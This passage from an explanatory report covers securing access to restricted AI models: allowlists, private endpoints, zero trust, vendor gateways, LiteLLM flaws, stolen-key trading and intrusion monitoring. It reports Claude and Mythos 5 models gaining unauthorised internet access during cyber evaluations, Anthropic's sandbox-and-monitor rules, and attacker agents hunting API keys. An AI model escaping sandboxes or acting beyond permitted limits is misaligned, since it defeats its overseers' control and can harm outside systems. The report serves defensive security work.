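OpenAI publishes the host names, such as `southcentralus.privatelink.api.openai.com`. An outsider who knows a name still has neither the private DNS entry nor an approved connection, so their request should fail before it reaches OpenAI.

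An internal-only DNS name offers much less protection by itself. An outsider's lookup fails, but if the server also has a public numerical address, anyone who knows that address can skip the lookup. When OpenAI's customers test a private connection, they similarly give their software the numerical address directly. A developer therefore has to block outside connections to the server as well as hide its name. Anthropic's *IP addresses* openly lists the numerical addresses that receive Claude requests, so that customers can set up their firewalls.

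Adding a private endpoint can also leave the public one open. Microsoft's hosted AI services, which include Azure OpenAI, accept connections from any network by default, according to *Configure Foundry Tools virtual networks*. If a customer adds a private endpoint, the service's name leads to the private address for machines inside the customer's network and to the public endpoint for everyone else. Unless an administrator also changes the default to "deny", an outsider with a key can still use the public endpoint. An administrator who tests only from the office won't notice this, because those requests go through the private endpoint.

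OpenAI's private connection has a similar weakness. It changes only the path requests take, and customers cannot combine it with an address list or mutual TLS. OpenAI's guide describes no setting that makes a key work only over the private connection, so a customer should assume a leaked key still works on the public API.

AWS customers can limit which models a private connection reaches. AWS warns that the default policy gives full access to Bedrock, but a customer can replace it with one that names the permitted models, and AWS re:Post's *Restricting AWS service access with VPC endpoint policies* gives an example. Such a policy would stop a contractor on that connection from switching to a restricted model. But Bedrock's older and newer request services use separate private endpoints, each with its own policy. AWS (2026) extended private connections to the newer, OpenAI-compatible service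 in February, so a customer who had restricted only the older endpoint would need to write a second policy.

### VPNs and isolated systems

A virtual private network (VPN) extends a private network to people working elsewhere. The user signs in at a gateway, which opens an encrypted tunnel to their device. The device can then reach internal systems as if it were in the office. Microsoft's customers can reach a private Azure OpenAI endpoint from their own premises through either a VPN or a virtual machine inside the cloud network.

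An outsider who knows the model's internal address gets no reply. They can still find the VPN gateway, which has to be reachable from the internet, and try a stolen login there. The VPN data that Mercor's attackers claimed to have might have helped with such an attempt. Malware on an employee's laptop can reach the model without a stolen login, because while the employee is connected, its requests can go through the same tunnel and arrive from a permitted address.

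A developer can also run a model on a system with no connection to any outside network. Even an outsider with the exact address and a valid key cannot reach it. People use the model at a terminal wired to the machine. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) call this arrangement "disproportionately restrictive" in most cases. It might suit a short test by a few employees in one building, but not Project Glasswing, whose members are spread across many countries. Isolation also ends if someone adds a connection, perhaps so that an engineer can do maintenance from home, and it does not prevent misuse by people with access to the terminal.

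### Zero trust

All these controls become weak when a developer trusts a whole vendor. If a developer admits every request from a data-labelling company's network, for example, the rule covers infected laptops and all the company's employees and contractors, including those who have never worked on the developer's models. Such a rule might have let in the contractors in the Mythos case.

Zero trust is an approach to security that avoids this. Rose and colleagues set it out in Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its central rule is never to trust a request because of its location alone. A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from a café, because the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside.

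NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) compares the older approach, which trusts everyone inside the network, to an airport where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust makes that trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects. For a restricted model, the checkpoint should be directly in front of the machines that run the model, not at the edge of the office network.

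A request under this approach goes through these steps:

1. A gateway stops the request before it reaches the model.
2. A program called the policy engine checks who the user is, what state their device is in and which model they want. It can also consider the time, the network location and the user's past behaviour.
3. If the request passes, a second program tells the gateway to open the connection. It can close the connection later if something changes.
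4. If the user asks for a different model, the engine makes a new decision. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another.

Location still matters in the second step. A company can refuse requests from overseas, for example, but it can also refuse a request from an allowed location if the laptop lacks security updates or the user lacks permission to use the model.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that zero trust has limits. An attacker with an employee's credentials and company laptop may still reach everything that employee can use. An administrator's mistake in the policy engine can open many systems at once, and if the engine goes offline, nobody can work. Companies can't impose their internal device rules on the general public, though they may be able to apply some to outsiders with whom they have a special relationship. Partners in a restricted-access programme fit that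 description, so a developer can reasonably demand more of them than of ordinary customers.

Network rules remain useful under zero trust. NIST (2023) recommended both network-level and identity-level policies in draft follow-up guidance. If a server is unreachable from the internet, scanners can't find it and strangers can't exploit flaws in its login software. A list of allowed addresses also blocks most uses of a leaked key, even if the key stays active for two months, as xAI's did.

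### One leaked key, three designs

Suppose a contractor at a vendor has permission to use `public-1` but not the restricted model `preview-1`. Her key leaks, and an outsider uses it to request `preview-1` from three places: a home connection, a personal laptop on the vendor's office network, and a managed laptop in that office that the outsider has infected with malware. The vendor controls the software on its managed laptops, and each laptop has a certificate whose private key cannot leave the machine. Only the last design below checks permission for each model.

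| Where the request comes from | Key only | Key and address list | Key, device certificate and per-model permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home connection | Works | Fails: unlisted address | Fails: no certificate |
| Personal laptop in the vendor's office | Works | Works | Fails: no certificate |
| Infected managed laptop in the office | Works | Works | Fails: no permission for `preview-1` |

The address list stops anyone who has only a copy of the key, which probably includes most people who find one on GitHub. The list doesn't stop a visitor to the office. Requests from the infected laptop also pass the certificate check, so only the per-model permission protects `preview-1`, and the outsider can still use `public-1`. If the contractor had permission for both models, the outsider could use both from the laptop under all three designs.

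If the contractor takes her managed laptop home, the address list blocks her unless she connects through the office VPN. With the certificate and per-model permission, she can work as usual. That design is safer and more convenient for her in this example, but someone has to issue the certificates and manage the laptops.

### What it costs to admit hundreds of partners

The main providers all offer some of these controls. OpenAI lets every API customer create address lists with up to 50 entries each. Microsoft allows up to 100 address rules for each resource, plus 100 for networks inside its own cloud. Anthropic limits the feature to Enterprise plans, and customers have to send their address ranges to its staff, according to its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*. Google Cloud customers can put a perimeter around a Gemini model and admit only known addresses, according to Google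 Cloud's *Allow public endpoint access to protected resources*.

Suppose 200 partner organisations each connect from four address ranges, such as two offices, a VPN and a cloud network:

```
200 partners × 4 ranges                   = 800 entries
800 entries, each changing once a year    ≈ 15 changes a week
100 rules ÷ 4 ranges                      = 25 partners on one Azure resource
```

A single list of all partners' IP addresses would be too long for Azure and would need constant attention. If each partner keeps its own list, the four entries fit easily, but 200 administrators must keep them correct. Anthropic warns that leaving out a range could lock users out of Claude. ChatGPT workspace administrators who block themselves can turn the list off, according to OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT*, but this removes every address restriction until someone turns the list back on.

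Google recommends testing a new perimeter in "dry run" mode, which logs the requests it would block but lets them through. Administrators can then find any offices they forgot to include before people there lose access, but the perimeter gives no protection until it is enforced. Perimeters can also be stricter than a partner expects. Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls* notes that turning one on for Gemini's coding tools cuts off company laptops outside it until an administrator writes an exception.

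Private connections require more work from each partner. OpenAI's customers have to request access from its staff, create an endpoint for each region and set up their own failover between regions. A partner whose programs run on AWS or Google Cloud must first build a connection into Azure. This may be reasonable for a large bank with a network team, but it is hardly reasonable for a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

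Rose and colleagues describe a way for two organisations to work together without VPNs or lists of each other's IP addresses. Both join a shared identity system, and the partner's employees connect through a web gateway or a program on their own devices. This suits people who travel or work from home, because their IP addresses change often. OpenAI recommends address lists for servers, which tend to keep the same address.

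Most of these controls are optional for the customer. That makes sense when a company is protecting its own key and bill. But the developer of a restricted model has more at stake than the partner does, and a partner's administrator can remove an address list that gets in the way. A developer that relies on the list needs to make it a condition of access and check that it stays on.

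## Access through vendors, evaluators and gateways

A developer can set conditions for the organisations it approves, but those organisations decide which of their staff, contractors and programs send the requests. Many use one shared key for all their requests. The developer then sees a valid request from an approved partner and cannot tell whether the person who typed it had permission to use the model.

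### Why outsiders need early access

Evaluators must test a model before launch for their results to influence the decision to release it. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has to wait for the commercial version cannot detect a dangerous ability before the public gets it. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, need early access for the same reason. Data-labelling vendors often work on versions that are still in training. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, according to Daily Sabah. Resellers build a restricted model into a product and need access for as long as they sell it.

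Evaluators and people who rate answers need very different access. An evaluator testing the worst a model can do may need it for several weeks with its safeguards off. A rater only needs a web page that shows the answers and records a choice. Giving raters an API key or letting them pick the model adds risk without helping them do the work.

### How permission passes along

Suppose a developer hires a vendor whose 40 contractors work on four models, ten on each:

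1. The developer approves the vendor and gives it one API key that covers all four models.
2. The vendor stores the key in its evaluation platform.
3. The vendor hires the contractors and gives each a login to the platform.
4. A contractor types a prompt, and the platform sends it to the developer with the vendor's key.

The developer vets the vendor and the vendor vets its contractors, but unless the vendor's platform keeps its own access list, nobody checks whether a particular contractor may use a given restricted model. Because the contractors share an account, the developer's log does not show who typed a prompt.

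The platform could add the contractor's name to each request. This would help an investigator, but an intruder who controlled the platform could write any name there. A signed token from a login system that the platform doesn't control would be harder to fake.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted system that uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code. It had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file gave its name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

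A vendor's platform can also fail to check which models each contractor is allowed to use. If a contractor assigned to a public model changes the model name in her request to a restricted one, the platform forwards the request with the vendor's key. The developer checks access for each model, but the vendor is allowed to use the restricted one, so the request succeeds.

Most of the controls in the earlier sections fail here because the contractor never needs to hold the key. The request comes from the vendor's usual server, which has an approved address and the right private key, so it passes both the address list and the certificate check. Issuing a new key would not help, because the platform would use it in the same way.

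The platform has two main remedies. It can check each contractor's permission before it forwards a request, or it can send the developer a token that carries only that contractor's permissions. With the token, the developer doesn't have to rely on the vendor's access list.

### How a gateway works

A gateway puts this arrangement into a product that a company can install. Its administrator stores the company's real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and gives each user or team a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway. When a request arrives, the gateway checks the virtual key and swaps it for a real one:

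```
User to gateway        Authorization: Bearer [Ana's virtual key]
                       "model": "preview-1"

Gateway to developer   Authorization: Bearer [the company's real key]
                       "model": "preview-1"
```

The gateway then returns the answer and records the usage and cost. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that administrators can also give users different roles, including read-only ones.

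Giving employees virtual keys through a gateway is safer than pasting the real key into every employee's program. An administrator can cancel an employee's virtual key without disturbing anyone else, and the employee never sees the real one. But an intruder who takes over the gateway gets every provider key at once.

Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a company that ran LiteLLM, the open-source gateway whose compromise led to the Mercor breach. The attackers probably got in through flaws in the exposed gateway. They copied the provider keys and the master key, which controls the gateway, then used a stolen database password to copy the virtual keys. They also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency.

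In another case, attackers altered RAGFlow, a tool for searching documents with AI, so that it sent them each new provider key an administrator entered. Any replacement keys entered on that server would also have gone to the attackers, so the owner of a compromised gateway needs to clean or rebuild the server before entering new keys.

### The LiteLLM flaws

The cloud security company Wiz produced the earlier finding that nearly one in ten exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted an example administrator key. Shriki (2026) explains in *Off Guard* that this 9.6% includes gateways that required no login, because LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator if the owner had not set up authentication.

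Wiz also found a flaw that let in callers with a made-up token. It affected the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools, such as databases or GitHub. That part had its own login check, which was meant to accept either a LiteLLM key or a token for the outside tool. If a token failed as a LiteLLM key, the software treated it as a token for the tool and opened a session, so even a single character worked. Wiz confirmed the problem on hundreds of public installations.

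An intruder could use this flaw to run whatever tools the owner had made available to all users. That could be serious, but calls to the models went through LiteLLM's main login check instead. Wiz found a further flaw that let an administrator run code on the server. Where the default key worked, any outsider could use it to become an administrator and run code too.

LiteLLM has released patches for these flaws. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has added the token flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and Wiz saw attempts against its decoys. But updating does not change a master key left at its default, so some of the 9.6% would remain open.

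In October 2026 the security company Check Point published two more flaws, both fixed in version 1.83.9. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives their severity scores as 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10. The first let users with minimal privileges reach administrative functions. The second, a confused deputy flaw, let any user make the gateway send a request containing its real provider key to a server the user chose. For a company approved to use a restricted model, the second flaw could be more damaging despite its lower score, because the stolen key might give access to that model from anywhere.

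Check Point advises companies to test whether limited roles actually restrict what users can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. The administrator's screen would have shown the intended roles even though the software failed to enforce them.

A company could also lose keys through LiteLLM without exposing a gateway to the internet. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were available for about 40 minutes. The stolen archive nevertheless contains 433,909 files, including AI provider keys. The security company Hudson Rock linked many of the files to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, which analysed a separate dataset, stressed that its similar count measures exposure, not confirmed breaches. Many files carry no company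 name, so some owners may not know they need to replace their keys.

### The trade in stolen access

LLMjacking is the theft of access to someone else's AI model. The thief avoids the bill, and the provider's records list the victim as the user. If the provider closes the account for abuse, the thief moves on to another.

SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a 2024 experiment in which the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub. Attackers tried it within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were sexual role-play, which suggested that someone was running a chatbot service for customers at Permiso's expense.

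Microsoft made similar allegations in a December 2024 lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139, and named four defendants in February 2025. Microsoft said that the network collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter AI accounts, and resold access along with instructions for making harmful images. It said that creators built the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, and users made the images. In such a trade, the person typing the prompt may never see the stolen key or know whose it is.

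By 2026 attackers were automating the search for more access. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions. The security company Symantec discovered the agent when its operators mistook a decoy for an unprotected model and sent it their full instructions. The agent was to find new targets, steal credentials and install mining software for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, using the hijacked model to plan the attacks. The targets included gateways and hastily deployed internal test systems, which often have unlisted endpoints.

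Amazon learned of a larger operation in the same way. Its chief information security officer, CJ Moses, reported that agents built with ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool, sent records of their attacks to Amazon's decoys from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents took keys from exposed AI applications and used them to pay for the search for more keys. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers may not have breached them all.

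The agents graded each credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. They treated keys public for more than 30 days as low-value, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). This rule is reasonable if most owners cancel leaked keys within a month, but it would have undervalued the xAI key that still worked after 59 days.

A separate AWS study suggests that such attacks are growing quickly. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software on AWS's decoy systems rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). The median time from AWS starting a decoy to the first attempt to exploit AI software on it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. These figures cover only decoys, so they don't show how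 many real systems attackers entered.

The published cases mostly concern ordinary paid models. But the software that searches for keys also tests what each key can access, so its users would probably notice a key from a company with access to a restricted model.

### Safer ways to give outsiders access

The developer can host the evaluation platform itself. Contractors then log in to the developer's system, which keeps the key on its server and checks which models each person may use. The developer has to run and secure the platform, but it no longer relies on a vendor's records to identify who is using a model. A contractor can still share her login.

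If the vendor keeps its own platform, separate keys for each project reduce the damage from a leak. In the example above, 40 contractors could each reach four models through the shared key:

```
one shared key         40 people × 4 models            = 160 combinations
one key per project    4 projects × 10 people × 1 model = 40 combinations
```

Each contractor needs only one model, so the shared key allows 120 unnecessary combinations of contractor and model. Separate keys remove them if the platform assigns each contractor to the right key. Separate keys also let the developer cancel one project without stopping the other three. Microsoft recommends a similar division within a gateway, where each team has its own virtual key and spending limit.

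Named accounts show which contractor sent each request, and expiry dates close accounts that the vendor forgets to close. Suppose four of the vendor's 40 contractors leave and are replaced each month, but the vendor never closes their accounts. After six months, 24 former contractors can still log in. If every account closes after 30 days unless a manager renews it, that number should stay at around four. Charnock and colleagues note that companies in other industries already give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically.

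The developer also needs the right to audit the vendor. An auditor could compare the list of open accounts with the people now on each project, then log in as a contractor and check that a request for a model outside the assignment fails. Charnock and colleagues also suggest separating duties so that, for example, the manager who approves accounts does not also use them.

Some evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read, could let them run their tests without receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that current enclaves require every party to be online at once, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. An enclave doesn't stop an evaluator from asking the model for an exploit, so the developer still needs to know who is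 using the model.

### The cost to independent evaluation

Tight controls can make evaluations less reliable. Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits may prevent statistically significant results, and that safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of test runs:

```
chance that 100 runs miss it    = 0.99^100    ≈ 37%
chance that 300 runs miss it    = 0.99^300    ≈ 5%
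```

If each run takes 50 requests, an evaluation of 300 runs takes 15,000. At 200 requests a day, the limit for one person in the earlier partner company example, that would take 75 days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A limit that suits an ordinary partner would make such an evaluation nearly useless, so evaluators need higher limits and closer monitoring.

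Evaluators also need access after launch if others are to repeat their tests on the same version. An account that expires with the contract prevents this unless the developer agrees to reopen it. A developer that hosts the platform may also be able to see the evaluator's test questions, which could make the evaluation less independent.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks of wider access with technical safeguards and practices from other industries, though they acknowledge that these take staff time developers may not have. Their paper appeared in January 2026, three months before outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. The incident does not refute their argument, since they recommend safeguards such as limiting each evaluator to what the job requires. But where those safeguards are missing, it weakens their view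 that leaks by outside parties are unlikely.

They also propose three levels of access, from sending prompts with minimal information about the model to examining and retraining it. A developer could set security requirements by level, so that a small evaluator who only sends prompts doesn't have to meet the same requirements as one who can alter the model.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

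On 31 August 2026 Anthropic announced rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The rules followed incidents in which the models themselves, rather than unauthorised users, gained access or acted without permission. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after someone mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

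Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

- Tests run by default in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The evaluator keeps the API keys outside the sandbox and verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the evaluator has the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirms that each test has a solution.
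- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor watches each run, alerts a person if the model goes beyond those limits, and ends the exercise.

Keeping the keys outside the sandbox also helps against human intruders, because someone who breaks into the sandbox cannot copy them. But the sandbox must still reach the model, typically through a relay that adds the key. An intruder could use the relay as a confused deputy by sending prompts through it, unless it accepts requests only for the model under test and only during a scheduled run.

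The rules do not require named accounts for the evaluator's staff, separate keys for each project or expiry dates, so an evaluator could follow them all and still let 40 people share one login. Anthropic asked its partners to commit to the rules but did not say how it would check that they complied. The companion practices it planned for partners with access to Mythos 5 could cover these points.

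Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under the new rules. The pause was reasonable, but it interrupted independent testing of the models for which such testing was most important.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Vendors can also expose a developer through the software they sell it. In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. Its researchers had spent several days trying to break in, then used AI agents that succeeded in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

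Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it "shut off their access the same day". IT之家's *Anthropic 确认其内部系统遭访问* reports that Anthropic switched off the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and that it found no evidence that anyone else had used those flaws.

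Cathedral's draft report also listed meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic did not confirm those categories, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the findings and called them serious, according to Inc. Russia. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic worked with outside software suppliers.

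In the April incident, outsiders used a restricted model through a vendor. Nobody has reported that Cathedral used a restricted model, but the systems it entered could help an attacker gain access to one. Partner records could show whom to target with a phishing email, and staff messages about an unreleased model could contain its name or address.

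## Detecting unauthorised use and ending it

Some outsiders will get past the controls on keys, networks and vendors, so a developer also has to detect them and cut them off. The published incidents suggest that detecting them is harder than cutting them off. In the Mythos case, Anthropic says it contained the access in 90 minutes, but about two weeks had passed before it knew about it.

### Monitoring requests and monitoring callers

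Content monitoring flags dangerous prompts and answers, such as a request for a working exploit. It can miss an outsider who asks only for harmless things, so a restricted model also needs identity monitoring, which checks the account that sent each request, where the request came from and which model it named. Identity monitoring alone can miss harmful requests from approved users.

The Mythos group reportedly made only harmless requests, such as building websites, to avoid notice. These requests look the same whether they come from a partner or an intruder, so even a perfect content monitor would have had nothing to flag. Identity monitoring had a better chance of detecting the group, because someone with access meant for other work was calling a model that Anthropic had announced that day.

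Launch day is a good time to watch callers closely. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was "effectively a challenge", which outsiders could win by claiming to have got in.

Content monitoring works better when it can compare requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes another example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. Comparing requests could expose a hacker who spreads an attack over many of them, but it would still miss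 an unauthorised user who only builds websites.

### Why most alerts are false

Unauthorised requests are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which ten are unauthorised. A detector flags 99% of the unauthorised requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

```
unauthorised requests flagged    10 × 99%          = 9.9
ordinary requests flagged        999,990 × 0.1%    ≈ 1,000
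total alerts                                       ≈ 1,010
share of alerts that are real    9.9 ÷ 1,010       ≈ 1%
```

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the whole batch takes about 84 hours, or two working weeks for one person. After a few hundred false alarms, that person may well start closing alerts without reading them properly.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would increase it much more. At a rate of 0.01%, about 9% of alerts would be real, and at 0.001% about half would be.

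Assessing whole accounts instead of individual requests also reduces false alerts. Suppose the million requests come from 5,000 accounts and one intruder sent all ten unauthorised requests from a single account. A detector that assessed each account's full history with the same error rates would produce about six alerts, one of them real. One person could check those in half an hour, but the developer would need to have kept the history.

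The 99% figure also assumes that unauthorised requests look different from ordinary ones. A content detector would flag an intruder's website prompts at the same 0.1% rate as anyone else's. If the Mythos group had sent 200 such prompts a day for two weeks, the detector would have flagged about three of the 2,800. A reviewer would have seen someone building a website and closed the alerts as false alarms.

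### Exact rules

A developer can also use rules that do not rely on probabilities, such as raising an alert whenever an account uses a restricted model that is not on that account's access list. If all ten unauthorised requests in the example break this rule and the list is correct, the developer gets ten alerts and no false alarms.

A service that can apply this rule should also refuse the requests. The alert is still useful, because someone who is refused may try another route. Alerts on successful requests can also reveal a broken access check, as long as the monitoring program uses a separate list. If it used the same list as the service, an entry added by mistake would let the contractor in without triggering an alert. A vendor's current project assignments would make a good second list.

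The rule does not catch an outsider who borrows an approved user's login, or a contractor who sends requests through the shared key of a vendor that is allowed to use the model. To find these people, a developer has to look for less certain signs.

### Signals of an intruder

A burst of requests for nonexistent models suggests that someone is guessing names. At ten guesses a second, an alert set to 20 failures a minute would go off after two seconds. An attacker making one guess every 12 seconds would stay below that limit, so the developer also needs a daily count. It should count each name only once, because a program with a typo may request the same wrong name thousands of times. This signal is weakest against a well-informed guesser, who may need only a few attempts. The Discord group reportedly knew Anthropic's naming format and might never have triggered an alert.

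An account's first use of a restricted model is worth checking, but an alert on every first use would also flag every legitimate user. A programme with 5,000 users could produce 5,000 alerts, many of them in launch week. The developer could limit the alerts to accounts opened for other projects, or ask each user's manager to confirm the first use.

If one key is used from many places, someone may have copied it. For example, if a person's key sends a request from London and another from Singapore 20 minutes later, its owner would have had to travel at more than 30,000 kilometres an hour to send both. But a company's program may run in both cities at once, and a VPN can make a user appear to be somewhere else, so the signal works best for credentials that belong to one person or one server. It also fails if outsiders connect through a vendor's platform, because the developer sees only the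 platform's address. The vendor would have to check its own login records.

A developer can plant decoy names, endpoints and keys, and investigate every attempt to use one, because these attempts have far fewer innocent explanations than other suspicious activity. A decoy name should follow the same format as the real ones so that someone guessing will try it. A decoy key should look genuine but open nothing. If the developer puts a different decoy key in each vendor's environment, the key that someone tries also shows which environment they got into.

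Decoys can catch people who send harmless prompts because they do not depend on what a caller asks. According to IT Brew, the scanners that looked for open models by asking how many US states there are sent that question about 27,000 times. A content filter would have no reason to flag the question. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise said that the answers help to tell one model from another and that a list of available models would be valuable to brokers who sell access.

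Decoys can still produce false alarms. Security researchers sometimes test leaked keys, as GitGuardian did with xAI's, and a company's own scanning software may find a decoy endpoint. Decoys can also miss an intruder who already has the right address and a working key, since that intruder has no need to try anything else.

### Logs and zero data retention

Much of this monitoring needs stored records, but many businesses do not want an AI developer to keep their data. Under zero data retention, the developer analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. Banks, law firms and drug companies have particular reason to want this because rules often restrict who may see their information.

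On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of customers who previously had zero retention. Its staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. Anthropic says these reviewers cannot suppress or alter the record of their access. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company said it expected the policy to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

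OpenAI did not do the same, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across several interactions without giving OpenAI access to the text. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after business customers raised concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for serious misuse and signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and send any flags to the customer without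 an Anthropic employee having to review them. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and in the meantime gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that customers now have to assign staff to review alerts. This makes sense for a stolen login, because the customer can ask the employee whether they sent the requests. But a busy customer may ignore the alert, as the xAI employee apparently did with GitGuardian's email, and the intruder would keep their access. For a restricted model, the developer should at least be told about any serious alert and whether anyone has dealt with it. OpenAI's design seems closer to this.

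The argument is mostly about prompts and answers, which identity monitoring barely needs. A record like this one would be enough to raise the alarm:

```
time       7 April, 14:02
key        vendor-platform-3
address    203.0.113.8
model      preview-1
result     200 (success)
```

A metadata record shows that a vendor's platform used a restricted model, but not what the user typed. Such records can still be sensitive because they reveal who uses a model and when. But a customer that refuses to let a developer store its legal documents might accept metadata records, which the developer could keep for a year or more.

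Developers need stored prompts to find out what an intruder did. Anthropic reviewed logs of the contractors' use before it judged the risk to be low. Keeping prompts for 30 days would have covered the contractors' two weeks of use, but not a much longer intrusion. If someone had used xAI's leaked key throughout the 59 days before GitGuardian contacted xAI, a company with a 30-day limit would have deleted the first 29 days of prompts, except any that an automated system had flagged.

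Investigating an incident can require searching a large amount of data. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. An earlier review of more than 141,000 test sessions had not found one of these incidents, which dated from January, and missing sessions delayed its discovery, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. These incidents did not involve human intruders, but gaps in the logs would also make an intruder harder to detect.

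### What to do after finding an intruder

The order of the response matters, because the intruder can keep using the model while staff investigate:

1. **Cut the session.** The developer closes the account's open connections and refuses new ones. An AI agent can work for hours in one session, and revoking a key may not stop a task that has already passed the access check.
2. **Revoke keys and tokens.** This has to include temporary tokens that the intruder obtained with the key and any new keys they created. Deleting the public copy of a leaked key, as happened after the second xAI leak, is not enough.
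3. **Find other affected models.** Staff search the logs for every model the credential called, then for other credentials that someone used from the same addresses. The first xAI key gave access to at least 60 models, so checking only the one in the original report could miss most of the damage.
4. **Preserve the logs.** The developer suspends automatic deletion and asks the vendor to do the same. With a 30-day limit, each day of delay loses another day of old records, so a second person should start on this while the first is revoking keys.
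5. **Fix the fault.** Renaming the model is no substitute. It breaks approved users' programs, and an outsider with a working credential can guess the new name as they guessed the old one. The developer should repair the access check and then repeat the intruder's request to confirm that it fails.
6. **Notify partners.** The vendor needs to know which accounts and systems to examine, and legitimate users of a revoked key need a new one. The developer may also have a legal duty to report the incident.

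If a model can write working exploits, the developer should usually cut off an intruder at once and learn what it can from the logs. Watching the intruder first may reveal accomplices or other stolen keys, but each extra answer could do harm that revoking access cannot undo.

When Anthropic investigated its models' escapes from test environments in July 2026, it was right to stop its cyber evaluations before confirming an incident. Anthropic says that it began reviewing transcripts on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, when it had found only possible cases of internet access. It identified three incidents on Friday and notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on Monday. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic lost some testing time by stopping early, but waiting could have allowed another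 incident.

### How long outsiders had access

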